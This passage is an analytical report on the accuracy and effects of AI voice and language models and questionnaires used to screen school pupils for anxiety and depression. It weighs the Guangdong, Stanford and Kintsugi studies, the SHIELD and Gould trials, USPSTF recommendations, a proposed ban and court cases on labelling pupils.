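These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy a little. Qin and colleagues divided the pupils at random, so the test pupils answered the same ten questions in the same application as the pupils in the training data. A school elsewhere, with different rooms and microphones, would be a harder test. With only 71 affected pupils, sampling error alone means the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 54% to 76%.

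### The same model in a school of 1,000 pupils

Precision falls when a condition is rarer, even if the model stays the same. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence and comorbidity of anxiety disorder in school-attending children and adolescents*, analysed a national survey of about 72,000 Chinese pupils aged 6 to 16. Parents filled in a checklist, and psychiatrists then interviewed the pupils with high scores and a random sample of the rest. The survey put the rate of any anxiety disorder at 4.7%, and of generalised anxiety disorder, the condition in the GAD-7's name, at 1.3%. (The types of disorder listed in the paper add up to only about 3.2%, so the 4.7% may include others.)

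Suppose the Guangdong model kept its 65% sensitivity and 87% specificity in a school of 1,000:

| Base rate | Affected pupils | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2%, as in the Guangdong test | 92 | 60 | 118 | 32 | 34% |
| 4.7%, any anxiety disorder | 47 | 31 | 124 | 16 | 20% |
| 1.3%, generalised anxiety disorder | 13 | 8 | 128 | 5 | 6% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes from row to row, because it depends on the number of unaffected pupils, who make up nearly the whole school in every row. In the last row, a counsellor would have more than 130 conversations to reach eight pupils with the disorder. Those conversations may do little harm if she has them quietly, but a flag can harm a pupil who turns out to be fine.

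The two lower rows probably overstate the model's accuracy. They use the sensitivity and specificity that Qin and colleagues measured against a questionnaire to estimate errors in predicting diagnoses, which the model has never been tested on.

### Depression, and what the sound adds

The depression results look better. The test set had 425 pupils, of whom 86 were over the PHQ-9 cut-off. With a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 89%, the model flagged about 97 pupils, roughly 59 of them correctly (a precision of 61%), and missed 27.

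Much of that improvement comes from a higher base rate, because one in five pupils in the depression set was over the cut-off, compared with one in eleven in the anxiety set. If depression had been as rare as anxiety, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a precision of about 39%.

Qin and colleagues also ran the model on the sound alone and on the transcript alone:

| Input | Anxiety: sensitivity | Anxiety: specificity | Depression: sensitivity | Depression: specificity |
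|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 10% | 95% | 35% | 86% |
| Words only | 61% | 88% | 62% | 86% |
| Both | 65% | 87% | 69% | 89% |

Using sound alone, the model caught only about 7 of the 71 anxious pupils and raised about 35 false alarms. The average of its sensitivity and specificity was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the sound to the words caught about three more anxious pupils but raised about seven more false alarms. For depression, the sound was of some use, catching about six more pupils with ten fewer false alarms. In both cases, most of the signal was in what the children said, as John Pestian found with the Cincinnati app.

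The researchers cut the silences out of the recordings before training, which may have made the sound less useful for screening. Long pauses were one of the signs that Pestian's program detected in suicidal teenagers. The remaining audio was also short, averaging 69 seconds for ten answers in the anxiety test set.

### A score the child has just given

Like the Aurora speech study, the Guangdong experiment tests software against a questionnaire, so it can't show whether the model finds pupils who hide their distress. Training on the questionnaire may even teach the model to miss them, because a girl who hides her anxiety on the form is labelled healthy in the training data.

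To find out how many pupils a screening misses, clinicians have to interview some of the pupils it did not flag. In the Chinese national survey, psychiatrists interviewed 2,871 randomly chosen pupils whose parents' answers had raised no concern, and 5.5% of them had at least one mental disorder. A similar check in Guangdong, with a few hundred pupils who had low scores, would have shown whether the model spotted any disorders the form had missed.

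Without that evidence, the model is an approximate version of the GAD-7 or PHQ-9. A school that already uses the questionnaire gains nothing from software that predicts the results with some errors. The software might help where pupils won't fill in a questionnaire but will talk, though that would need separate testing.

### How well the questionnaires match a clinical interview

The questionnaires are also sometimes wrong. Researchers usually check a questionnaire's results against a clinical interview, in which a trained interviewer goes through the diagnostic criteria with each person. The Cochrane review *How accurate are GAD-7 and GAD-2 questionnaires for detecting anxiety disorders?* covers such studies of the GAD-7, but only in adults.

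Studies of young people are more scattered. *Comparison and application of depression screening tools for adolescents* cites a trial among high school pupils in Pennsylvania. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy* pools eight validation studies of the PHQ-9, covering 1,925 adolescents and students in six African countries. *Translation, cultural adaptation and validation of Patient Health Questionnaire* tests the GAD-7 and the PHQ-A, a version of the PHQ-9 for adolescents, in Nepal, and cites a similar South African study. *Assessing anxiety among adolescents in Hong Kong* tests the GAD-7 on people aged 15 to 24.

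| Group | Questionnaire | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school pupils, Pennsylvania | PHQ-9 | 89% | 73% |
| Adolescents and students, six African countries | PHQ-9 | 85% | 88% |
| Adolescents, Nepal | PHQ-A | 90% | 71% |
| Adolescents, Nepal | GAD-7, cut-off 7 | 83% | 61% |
| Adolescents, South Africa | GAD-7, cut-off 6 | 75% | 67% |
| Ages 15 to 24, Hong Kong | GAD-7, cut-off 7 | 78% | 81% |

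The depression questionnaire identifies depressed young people fairly well. It is less good at ruling out depression in those who don't have it, and in the African studies its specificity varied a lot from place to place. In Nepal, only 31% of the adolescents over the PHQ-A cut-off had depression.

The GAD-7 is weaker. In Hong Kong its precision was 6%, so 94 of every 100 young people over the cut-off did not have generalised anxiety disorder. Its sensitivity of 78% and specificity of 81% were respectable, and the precision was low largely because the disorder was rare. Together, these figures imply that only about 1.5% of the sample had it, which is close to the rate among Chinese pupils.

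None of these GAD-7 studies found that 10, the cut-off used in Guangdong, worked best. *Validation of brief screening instruments for internalizing and externalizing disorders* found that the best cut-off among adolescents in Mozambique was 5. With a cut-off of 10, some of the Guangdong pupils the model learned to treat as healthy might well have had an anxiety disorder.

Many pupils who scored at or above the cut-off of 10 probably did not have generalised anxiety disorder. About 9% of the pupils in the Guangdong anxiety set scored that high, while 1.3% of pupils in the national survey had the disorder. If the two groups were alike, at most one in seven pupils with such a score could have had it. They weren't quite alike, since the survey left out Guangdong and its researchers suspect that stigma kept some families from reporting problems, but the difference would have to be very large to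 close the gap. Qin and colleagues write that a score of 10 or more indicates the presence of the disorder, but a score on the form isn't enough to show that.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Poor performance of PHQ-9 and GAD-7 in screening clinical depression and anxiety*, judged both questionnaires inadequate for Chinese children and adolescents. They compared the scores of 2,237 young people in Yunnan with clinical diagnoses. Everyone in the sample had already screened positive for some problem. The questionnaires would look more accurate in a whole school, which would include pupils with scores near zero, who are easy to classify. But the result is discouraging for counsellors who want to use the scores to decide which flagged pupils are really ill, because those pupils, like the ones in the study, have already screened positive.

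In *A Chinese adaptation of the Patient Health Questionnaire for Adolescents (PHQ-A)*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied 248 participants aged 12 to 18 in Guangdong. All of them already had a diagnosis of major depression, so the study can't show how many healthy pupils the form would flag.

### The GAD-7 in primary school

About a third of the pupils in the Guangdong anxiety set (2,664) were in grades 4 to 6, when Chinese children are usually between 9 and 12. The depression set had only pupils in grades 7 to 9. The anxiety results therefore depend a good deal on whether the GAD-7 works for children as young as nine.

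The evidence for that age is thin. The study that Qin and colleagues cite for the scale tested it on adolescents, and the youngest people in the Hong Kong study were 15. The largest Chinese study, *Psychometric Properties of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder Scale-7 Item (GAD-7)*, covers 67,281 pupils aged 10 to 17, a fifth of them aged 10 or 11. Its results support the scale's reliability, meaning roughly that the seven items consistently measure one thing. But the researchers did no diagnostic interviews, and they call for studies that include them. Reliability doesn't show that a score of 10 means the same at age ten as at age thirty.

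It is also hard for a nine-year-old to judge whether worry bothered her on "several days" or "more than half the days" of the past two weeks. Some researchers have tried forms better suited to children. *Trastorno de Ansiedad Generalizada-7 (GAD-7)* reports good reliability and validity for an illustrated version of the scale, though its developers acknowledge the limits of their sample. *Validating the Revised Child Anxiety and Depression Scale* (2025) reports encouraging first results for a 25-item questionnaire with Chinese preadolescents. If the researchers in Guangdong had used a children's scale for the primary pupils, the answers used to train the model would have been easier to trust for that age group.

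### Predicting illness years ahead

A Stanford University study avoids the problem of a score given in the same session by comparing children's speech with diagnoses made years later. *Natural language processing of youth speech predicts psychopathology across adolescence* (Antonacci, Giampetruzzi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 204 children aged 9 to 13, none of whom had a mental health diagnosis at the time. Interviewers had asked them about bad experiences such as accidents, bullying, divorce and violence at home. When the team assessed the children again four or six years later, about 41 (20.1%) had a mood or anxiety disorder.

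The software analysed transcripts, not the sound of the voice. Antonacci and colleagues tried four methods, from counting types of word to using a language model to turn whole sentences into numbers. How the children talked predicted more than what had happened to them. NIH's *A child's language may predict the arrival of depression and anxiety disorders* (2026) lists the main warning signs as heavy use of "I" and "me", words of absolute certainty, and many small connecting words such as prepositions, which may reflect a habit of going over things repeatedly.

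Stanford's *Kids' speech can signal risk of future mental health problems* describes the models as "very accurate" and better than a panel of human experts. The results in the paper's supplement are less impressive. Its main measure is the AUC, the chance that a model scores a child who later became ill higher than one who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A simple model using the child's background and the experts' ratings scored 0.70. Adding the children's language raised this to between 0.71 and 0.74, which Antonacci and colleagues call "modest improvements".

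In children, adding the language model's reading of the sentences made little difference. The simple model flagged about 73 of the 204 children, and 26 of those later became ill. With the language model's reading added, it also flagged about 73, of whom 28 became ill. Both versions missed about a third of the children who became ill, and more than three in five of their flags were false alarms. These figures use the thresholds that worked best for these same 204 children, so the results would probably be slightly worse in a new group.

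The comparison with experts also needs care, because the panel rated how severe each child's stressful experiences were and wasn't trying to predict who would become ill. The language features showed a clearer gain on a different measure, explaining more than twice as much of the variation in later mental health as the human ratings did, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Models Analyze Children's Speech to Predict Future Mental Health*.

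Some of the signal may also come from the interviewer. The team used software to remove the interviewer's speech, but the supplement's list of sentences that most raised a child's predicted risk includes "Okay, and what happened with them?" The list of sentences that most lowered it includes "Therapist, psychologist, psychiatrist?" Both read like an adult's questions. An interviewer asks what happened next when a child has just reported something bad, so leftover questions would give the model clues about how the interview went. The therapist question also casts some doubt on Stanford's statement that mentioning therapists was among the strongest protective signs. An application that asks every pupil the same ten questions would not provide such clues.

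Ian Gotlib, who led the research, hopes smartphone recordings could one day be enough, and says the next step is a larger dataset. The children in this study talked for far longer than the pupils in Guangdong. They spoke for about 30 minutes on average according to NIH, or an hour and a half according to Stanford, which may be counting the whole session. Many also came from well-off families, with 94 of the 146 families in the supplement's income table earning more than $100,000 a year.

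Plain questions about symptoms are still hard to improve on. *Prediction of mental health risk in adolescents* (2025) describes a model that used current symptoms to predict which children would move into the highest-risk group within a year. It reached an AUC of 0.84 in a study of more than 11,000 American children. Predicting a change within a year is easier than predicting a diagnosis six years ahead, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Even so, a developer who wants schools to record children should have to show that the recording adds accuracy beyond a few questions on paper.

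### A voice model trained on adults

Screening by the sound of the voice worked better in a much larger American project. In *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety*, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz (2026) describe a model they built at the company Kintsugi from about 65,000 recordings. Adults talked for about a minute on a neutral subject, such as a favourite holiday, and filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. In a test on about 5,000 new people, the model's sensitivity and specificity both averaged 71% across several cut-offs.

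In a school where 100 of 1,000 pupils were over the cut-off, a tool with those rates would correctly flag 71 of them and wrongly flag 261 others. Of all the pupils it flagged, 21% would be over the cut-off.

To find out how much of this accuracy came from the voice itself, the developers cloned the voices of people in the test and had every clone read the same passage from *Frankenstein*. Sensitivity and specificity fell from 70% to 62%. That is still better than the 50% expected from chance, so the sound of a voice does seem to carry some useful information, though cloning may have distorted it. The signal was much stronger than the one Qin and colleagues found for anxiety. The difference may come from the amount of data, the removal of silences from the Guangdong recordings, or the age of the speakers. The study did not test the Kintsugi model on children, and its training data is a poor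 match for a boy whose voice is breaking.

Another of their results should worry a school that wants separate flags for anxiety and depression. People's scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the model's two scores had a correlation of 0.999. The model was in effect giving the same score twice, and Abramenko and colleagues don't know why. It may be picking up general distress, which would still be useful to a counsellor as long as the score wasn't presented as showing which condition the pupil had.

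### Errors by sex, age, language and disability

An average doesn't show whether a tool works well for some pupils and badly for others. Qin and colleagues report no results by sex, school year or dialect. Abramenko and colleagues balanced their groups by sex and ethnicity but report accuracy only for all participants combined.

Chinese girls score higher than boys on the GAD-7, and older pupils score higher than younger ones. Yet psychiatrists in the national survey diagnosed generalised anxiety disorder in 1.27% of girls and 1.25% of boys. If both findings hold, a single cut-off flags more girls without finding many more who are ill. But the survey may have missed anxious girls, because it began with a checklist for parents, who may overlook a daughter who worries quietly. The researchers in Nepal recommended different cut-offs for boys and girls and for younger and older adolescents.

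A model trained on GAD-7 scores would learn any such bias in them. The Stanford team checked for this in its own data and found no significant difference between boys and girls in how well language predicted symptoms, but 204 children are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Language is a more practical worry in Guangdong, where many families speak Cantonese, Hakka or Teochew at home. The interviews were in Mandarin, and people corrected the speech recogniser's transcripts against the recordings. No school would do that for a thousand pupils, so the model would receive faulty transcripts for children with strong accents. Since most of the signal is in the words, the published accuracy may not hold for these children.

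Disability could distort the result in several ways. A pupil with a stammer or a hearing loss may speak slowly or unevenly for reasons unrelated to mood. A pupil with a long illness may score points on the PHQ-9 for tiredness, poor sleep and poor appetite. Pupils who hardly speak may be missing from the test results, because Qin and colleagues removed silent recordings and those shorter than a second. These are reasons to check for errors, and a school shouldn't assume that its supplier has done so.

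The anxiety test had 71 affected pupils. If they were split evenly by sex, each half would have about 35, and chance alone could move each half's sensitivity by some 16 percentage points in either direction. Only a handful would have any one disability. A supplier would need several hundred affected pupils from each group before it could tell a school that the tool works equally well for all of them.

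## What a label of anxiety or depression does to a pupil

When a school follows up on pupils flagged by screening, it will talk to some who are ill and many who aren't, and all of them will learn that they were flagged. Some may be relieved that an adult has finally noticed, while others may go home wondering what is wrong with them.

Most research on labels concerns diagnoses by clinicians, not flags from a school. "Possibly depressed" carries less authority than "you have depression", so a pupil may dismiss it more easily. But a flag comes without the explanation and treatment plan that usually accompany a diagnosis.

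### How young people see themselves

Much of the evidence comes from interviews with small groups. O'Connor, Kadianaki and colleagues (2018), in *How does psychiatric diagnosis affect young people's self-concept and social identity?*, brought together 38 such studies. All the participants had a recognised diagnosis, such as depression, bipolar disorder, autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Their experiences were mixed:

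- In 14 studies, the diagnosis helped young people understand themselves. "I always felt different, and now I know why," said one.
- In 13, it gave them a sense of belonging, often through friends with similar problems.
- In 14, the first reaction included shock, dejection or distress.
- In 16, young people had a distinctly negative view of themselves, for instance as inferior or damaged.
- In 11, they said the diagnosis had cost them opportunities in education, work or relationships.

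These are counts of studies, so they don't show how many young people ended up better or worse off. O'Connor and colleagues point out that most of the studies couldn't separate the effect of the diagnosis on self-worth from the effect of the symptoms. Young people found less to be proud of in depression than in autism, which some described as a gift. But in three studies, participants felt that living through depression had made them stronger.

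Much of the relief came from learning that their difficulties had a name and weren't their fault, and a diagnosis often led to treatment. A score of 12 on the PHQ-9 can't give a pupil that explanation, but it can frighten her just as much. Until a clinician has seen her, a flag may therefore bring more of the harm of a diagnosis than of the benefit. This is an inference from studies of diagnosis, not screening, but it is a good reason to keep the wait for a proper assessment short.

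It may also matter whether a pupil adopts the label herself. *Self-labeling and its effects among adolescents diagnosed with mental disorders* reports interviews with 54 American adolescents in treatment. Those who used psychiatric terms for their own problems reported more depression and more shame about being ill. *Depression self-labeling in U.S. college students* (2024) found that students who called themselves depressed felt less control over their depression. Both studies questioned people only once, so neither can show whether using the label made people feel worse or feeling worse made them more likely to use it.

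In *Effects of mental health stigma on loneliness, social isolation, and relationships*, young people with depression said that a formal diagnosis made it harder to stop feeling that they weren't good enough. Many called their first diagnosis a turning point in how they saw themselves. But *I Was Embarrassed to Go and See a Counsellor*, a review that quotes the same interviews, notes that young people reported much the same stigma with or without a formal diagnosis of depression. Some of the shame people attribute to the label may come from the illness and from how others react to it.

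Evidence from China is thinner. For *What makes Chinese adolescents "trapped" in severe mental illness?*, Wu, Chiu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 31 adolescents about their illness and what the diagnosis meant to them. The adolescents talked a lot about years of stress and poor ways of coping. They were far more ill than most pupils a school would flag. For *A mixed-method systematic review of the perspectives of young people*, Gill, Jones and colleagues (2024) found 13 studies of young people, carers and professionals, and judged the literature too limited for firm conclusions even for diagnoses.

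### Classmates and teachers

A pupil whom the office calls out of class an hour after a screening loses the choice of whom to tell, which a patient at a clinic usually has. The Pennsylvania pupils whom Sekhar and colleagues interviewed preferred counselling outside school or after hours, so that nobody would see them going. They had reason to worry, since *Psychosocial outcomes of mental illness stigma in children* (Ferrie et al., 2020) found that young people kept their distance from peers with mental health problems and felt more accepted in their own groups for doing so.

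Experiments have tried to isolate the effect of the label by asking people about a fictional character with or without a diagnosis. O'Connor and colleagues report that the label increased prejudice in some of these experiments and made no difference in others. Young people judge ADHD more harshly than depression. A depression label may add little to what classmates already think of a boy who is withdrawn and often in tears. It could matter more after a false alarm, because then only the label sets the pupil apart.

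Teachers could affect a pupil through their expectations. According to labelling theory, people treat someone differently once they know the label, which makes the expected behaviour more likely. O'Connor and colleagues cite studies of children with ADHD that support this, and a long-term study of autism that found no worsening in children's social behaviour after a diagnosis. These findings are weak evidence about the effects of flagging a pupil for depression. A teacher who knows about the flag may set the pupil less homework, which could help one who is ill but let a healthy one fall behind.

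### Treatment and the file

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of experts that advises on preventive care, says in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Children and Adolescents* (2022) that the possible harms of screening include unnecessary referrals and treatment, labelling, anxiety and stigma. The panel thinks talking treatments are likely to do little harm. Antidepressants are a greater concern, because American regulators require a warning that doctors should watch people closely for suicidal thoughts when they start the drugs.

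A school can't prescribe drugs, so a healthy pupil would get them only if a doctor also made a mistake. Pupils still worry about being given drugs. In the Pennsylvania interviews, they were more comfortable with counselling than with medication, and one expected a lot of parents to "freak out" and go straight to pills. For most healthy pupils, a false alarm probably causes some worry and an awkward conversation, and takes a few hours of the family's time.

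A flag can also stay on file long after the two weeks it describes. If, at the start of secondary school, a counsellor reads that a boy was at risk of depression at eleven, she may offer help sooner or expect less of him. The young people in O'Connor and colleagues' review often lowered their ambitions after a diagnosis. One had planned on university and now hoped to "graduate high school and maybe go to college". No study described here has followed pupils whose only label was an old screening result.

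### Does asking about suicide cause distress?

Parents and schools sometimes fear that a question about suicide will put the idea into a child's head. Gould and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating iatrogenic risk of youth suicide screening programs*, tested this with 2,342 pupils at six high schools in New York State. They randomly assigned classes to a survey with or without questions about suicide. They measured pupils' mood straight afterwards and again two days later, in a second survey that also asked about suicidal thoughts.

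The two groups hardly differed. On the mood scale, where a higher score means more distress, pupils who had answered the suicide questions averaged 5.5 straight after the first survey, and the others averaged 5.1. Two days later, the averages were 4.3 and 3.9. In the second survey, 4.7% of the first group and 3.9% of the others reported suicidal thoughts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

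Pupils who were already at risk did no worse either. Among depressed pupils, those who had answered the suicide questions were less distressed than those who hadn't, and 18.9% of them reported suicidal thoughts, against 23.8% of the others. Gould suggested that being asked may have been a relief.

This is good evidence that the ninth item of the PHQ-9 does no immediate harm. But the experiment measured the effect of a question over two days, not what happens when the school calls a pupil to the office because of her answer or when her parents hear about it.

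### The SHIELD trial

The best evidence on what happens after a flag comes from SHIELD, the trial in Pennsylvania high schools from which the interviewed pupils came. Sekhar, Schaefer and colleagues (2021), in *Screening in High Schools to Identify, Evaluate, and Lower Depression Among Adolescents*, report results for 12,909 pupils at 14 schools. In each school they assigned two of the four year groups at random to universal screening. These pupils filled in the PHQ-9 on a tablet, which took a median of 71 seconds. In the other two year groups, staff referred pupils whose behaviour worried them, as usual.

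The trial flagged any pupil who scored above 10 or gave a positive answer to the item on self-harm. A team of school staff and outside mental health workers then decided whether a flagged or referred pupil needed further help. The main outcome was the number of pupils who took up at least one treatment or service the team recommended.

| | Universal screening (6,473 pupils) | Usual referral (6,436 pupils) |
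|---|---|---|
| Flagged or referred for possible depression | 1,026 (15.9%) | 200 (3.1%) |
| Team confirmed a need for follow-up | 233 (3.6%) | 64 (1.0%) |
| Started treatment or another service | 80 (1.2%) | 35 (0.5%) |

Screening roughly doubled the share of pupils who started getting help. In a school of 1,000, that means about seven more pupils. To reach them, the school would have to flag about 127 more pupils, or around 18 for each extra pupil who got help.

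Most of those flags may have been correct. Across both groups, 929 pupils had no confirmation on record, but for over 80% of them the school had recorded a meeting or an outside referral and nothing after that. Some of these pupils may have got help that the trial didn't record. The pandemic also closed schools before many pupils could be screened, and staff accidentally offered the questionnaire to 7% of the comparison group. Both problems probably made screening look less effective than it was.

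Families were a larger obstacle than the questionnaire. Of the 297 pupils with a confirmed need, 180 didn't start anything new. The school couldn't get a parent's permission for 81 of them, 61 were already in treatment, and 20 refused.

SHIELD counted flags, confirmations and first appointments but didn't measure whether anyone felt better. It therefore can't show whether 80 of the flagged pupils recovered sooner or whether the other 946 were upset unnecessarily. Its schools also volunteered, and another withdrew after one day because of the demands on staff time.

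Another, smaller American trial, in four Pennsylvania high schools, also found that more pupils started treatment after screening, but a trial in California middle schools found no effect. *Screening for depression in children and adolescents in primary care*, a systematic review, excluded the California trial because it too had recorded only referrals, consent and care, not the pupils' mental health.

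### What official bodies recommend

The USPSTF looks at whether a preventive service does more good than harm to people without symptoms. Its recommendations of October 2022, in the statement on depression and in USPSTF's *Anxiety in Children and Adolescents* (2022), depend on age:

| Age | Anxiety | Depression | Suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or under | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |
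| 8 to 11 | Screen | Not enough evidence | Not enough evidence |
| 12 to 18 | Screen | Screen | Not enough evidence |

"Not enough evidence" means that the panel can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the harms. It isn't advice against screening.

The panel wrote these recommendations for doctors' surgeries. It calls for a diagnostic assessment after every positive result for anxiety, and for enough staff to diagnose and treat young people who screen positive for depression. A school that flags pupils but has nowhere to refer them does not follow these recommendations.

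Even in a doctor's surgery, the evidence for screening is indirect. The panel found no study that compared the health of screened and unscreened young people, so it reasoned that questionnaires find many of those who are ill and that treatment helps them. For anxiety, the evidence that treatment helps is fairly strong. In four trials with 321 young people, those who had cognitive behavioural therapy were 2.7 times as likely to recover as those who had usual care or were on a waiting list. But these results may not apply to pupils flagged by screening, who may not want treatment, unlike families who join a treatment trial.

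Other experts recommend wider screening for suicide risk. MDedge reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention and specialists from the National Institute of Mental Health advise screening everyone aged 12 or over, and children aged 8 to 11 when there is a clinical reason.

The Illinois plan starts in grade 3, when pupils are about eight, so a questionnaire like the PHQ-9 would reach them three or four years before the age at which the USPSTF recommends screening for depression. The age groups in Guangdong happen to fit this advice better, since only the anxiety interviews included primary pupils.

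The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force's 2022 advice on children could change, because Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who announced eight new members in September, opposes school screening (HHS, *Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026) reports that the panel met in November to take up recommendations for the first time since March 2025. The three it considered concerned cervical cancer, alcohol and perinatal depression, so the 2022 advice still stands.

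### The case for a ban

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants states to prohibit universal screening in schools. In *Universal Mental Health Screening in Schools*, which sets out the argument, Gorman (2026) says nobody has shown that screening leaves fewer young people ill. Supporters expect it to, because they say finding problems early prevents worse ones. Gorman argues that the studies they cite measure whether screening leads to referrals and treatment, and that a referral is only useful if the pupil needed it and the treatment worked.

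She adds that most flags are false alarms and that screening mainly finds pupils the school already knows about. The new cases tend to be mild. American schools must already look for children with disabilities, including mental health conditions, through a process with fuller assessments and stronger rules on parents' consent. Many schools also can't follow up on what they find. In a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, 52% of public schools did not report being able to provide mental health services effectively to every pupil in need.

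Gorman's example is Oxford High School in Michigan, where a 15-year-old shot and killed four classmates in 2021. The district had counsellors and software that scored pupils' risk, and the software had flagged the boy for years. But the staff who dealt with him had no access to it or training in it. Gorman thinks this shows that screening gives schools an illusion of having acted.

The point about outcomes is good. It applies to SHIELD, and the USPSTF's own review confirms the gap. But the lack of a demonstrated benefit doesn't mean that screening is "ineffective", as Gorman concludes, because a trial that never measured pupils' health can't show that screening failed to improve it. She has more support from a large trial in which access to mental health services at school had no effect on test scores or attendance, though a pupil can feel much better without getting higher marks.

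Her evidence of harm is also indirect. She cites a survey in which 58% of doctors admitted to diagnosing autism when they were unsure, and research showing that the youngest children in a school year are more likely to be diagnosed with ADHD. Both findings are worrying, but they concern clinicians' decisions about other conditions. The Gould trial tested directly for one possible harm of screening and did not find it.

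SHIELD gives mixed evidence on the claim that screening finds only pupils the school already knows about. Staff said afterwards that many of the flagged pupils were already known to them or in treatment, which supports Gorman, but the school teams confirmed a need for help in more than three times as many pupils with screening as without it. In Oxford, the software was right about the boy and nobody used it. That supports spending the money on follow-up first, but it is a weak argument against asking pupils.

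Gorman's model law would forbid universal screening even where parents opt in. A school could still screen an individual pupil someone is concerned about, with a parent's written consent each time. The law covers web and app-based tools, and a state could withhold up to 2% of a district's annual funding for a first violation. The ban on opt-in programmes is in tension with the brief's concern for parents' rights, because it takes the decision away from parents who want their child screened.

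### Ordinary distress and disorder

Another worry is that talk about mental health creates some of the problems it describes. The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed this in 2023 as the prevalence inflation hypothesis. They accept that awareness campaigns help some people recognise a real disorder, but suggest that others start to see ordinary distress as a disorder and behave accordingly. A girl who decides that her nerves before a presentation are an anxiety disorder may begin to avoid presentations, which makes her more anxious.

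Universal screening could have the same effect on a large scale, since it teaches every pupil a list of symptoms and then tells some pupils that they have too many. In *The rise of diagnostic identities in society*, Veldmeijer and van Os (2026) argue that people increasingly explain everyday problems in psychiatric terms because of digital culture and health systems that require a diagnosis before paying for care. *The DSM needs more than revision*, a 2026 essay on the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, describes diagnosis as a potential "identity intervention", particularly for children.

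Ahuvia, Fox and Schleider found that adolescents with a more accurate understanding of depression had worse clinical outcomes, which fits the hypothesis. But a teenager who has been depressed for two years has more reason to read about depression than one who hasn't, so the illness may have led to the knowledge.

The Gould trial is evidence against a quick effect, because answering the questions didn't make pupils feel worse. But the trial lasted two days, and the hypothesis is about effects over months. SHIELD had large groups assigned at random, so it could have tested the hypothesis by measuring everyone's mood a year later and comparing pupils who went through screening with those who didn't.

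The effect of a flag may depend largely on what an adult tells the pupil afterwards. A counsellor who tells a boy that most people sleep badly before exams, and that it usually passes, is correcting the misreading that Foulkes and Andrews fear, in which pupils take ordinary distress for a disorder. If he gets an automatic message that he has "moderate anxiety", nobody corrects it. But a pupil who has thought for a year that she is lazy may need someone to tell her that she is ill.

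### Merriken and Rhoades

American families went to court over the labelling of pupils long before schools had screening software. In the early 1970s, schools in Norristown, Pennsylvania, planned to use a questionnaire to find eighth-graders who might go on to abuse drugs. Pupils were to say whether their parents had hugged and kissed them good night when they were small, and to name classmates who behaved oddly. Staff would then have arranged group sessions and other help for the pupils identified. Sylvia Merriken, the mother of one of the pupils, sued.

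In *Merriken v. Cressman* (1973), a federal judge stopped a school screening programme because it violated a family's right to privacy. The schools had at first planned to treat parents' silence as consent, and their later letter to parents didn't explain the risks. The judge also wrote that the programme's label could stay with a child for life, so "the margin of error must be almost nil". He worried that pupils would come to fit the label and that classmates would turn on those who refused to take part.

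No mental health questionnaire comes close to that standard, and neither does the Guangdong model, whose anxiety flags were wrong two times out of three. Applying the standard strictly would rule out almost all screening. The label in Norristown was also worse, since calling a child a "potential drug abuser" accuses her of something she hasn't done, while "possibly depressed" suggests that she needs help. The ruling came from a single trial judge and doesn't bind other courts. Still, schools could sensibly adopt his idea that a more damaging label requires a more accurate test.

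The second dispute concerned TeenScreen, a programme based on the research of David Shaffer, a psychiatrist at Columbia University. In 2005 it screened more than 55,000 teenagers at 460 sites in 42 states, according to Scientific American. Pupils answered a short questionnaire on a computer, and those who screened positive then saw a mental health worker.

Chelsea Rhoades took the TeenScreen test at her high school in Indiana in December 2004, when she was 15. Her family said staff told her afterwards that she had obsessive-compulsive disorder and social anxiety disorder. They also said her parents had never agreed to the test. The family sued the school district and the local mental health centre in 2005. The case set no national precedent. TeenScreen closed in 2012.

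If the family's account is right, the programme gave a teenager two diagnoses based on a few minutes at a computer and a short conversation. Screening programmes promise not to do this. Keeping that promise depends on whether the person who delivers the result can explain what "positive" means to a fifteen-year-old hearing it for the first time.

### When the label comes from software

An AI score might make a label harder to argue with. A pupil flagged by a questionnaire knows what she answered and can explain, for example, that she slept badly because of a new baby at home. If a voice model flags her, she has no answers to explain. The result also sounds like a measurement, like a temperature reading, so a girl who feels fine may start to wonder whether it is right.

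Adults could make the same mistake. A voice model trained on the form's results partly repeats them, so if both flag a boy, a teacher might wrongly see two independent tests that agree.

None of the studies described above tested how a label generated by AI affects a pupil. The young people in O'Connor and colleagues' review had diagnoses from people, and the pupils in the Gould and SHIELD trials answered written questions. The young people whom Higson-Sweeney and colleagues interviewed were sceptical of AI predictions, but none of them had received a score, and it is easier to doubt a score given to somebody else than one's own.

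A related experiment suggests that the worry is reasonable. The psychologists Matthew Lebowitz and Woo-kyoung Ahn gave adults a sham saliva test and told some of them, chosen at random, that they had a genetic predisposition to depression. Those people then remembered more symptoms of depression from the previous two weeks than people who were told they had no predisposition.

Researchers could study the same effect in schools without telling pupils anything false. They could give flagged pupils their real results with a counsellor present, and choose at random whether the counsellor says the result came from the form or from an AI analysis of the pupil's voice. A few weeks later, they could ask the pupils how they feel, whether they believe the result and whether they have talked to anyone about it.

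## Supervision by teachers, social workers and clinicians

Qin and colleagues report that teachers and social workers guided the Guangdong pupils as they gave consent. Adults in this role can keep a class quiet and restart a frozen laptop, but they may never see the results or be able to act on them. The term "supervision" tends to be used for all three jobs that a school screening needs: running the session, checking what the software produced, and acting on it. A programme can do one of these well without assigning anyone to the others.

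### Running the session

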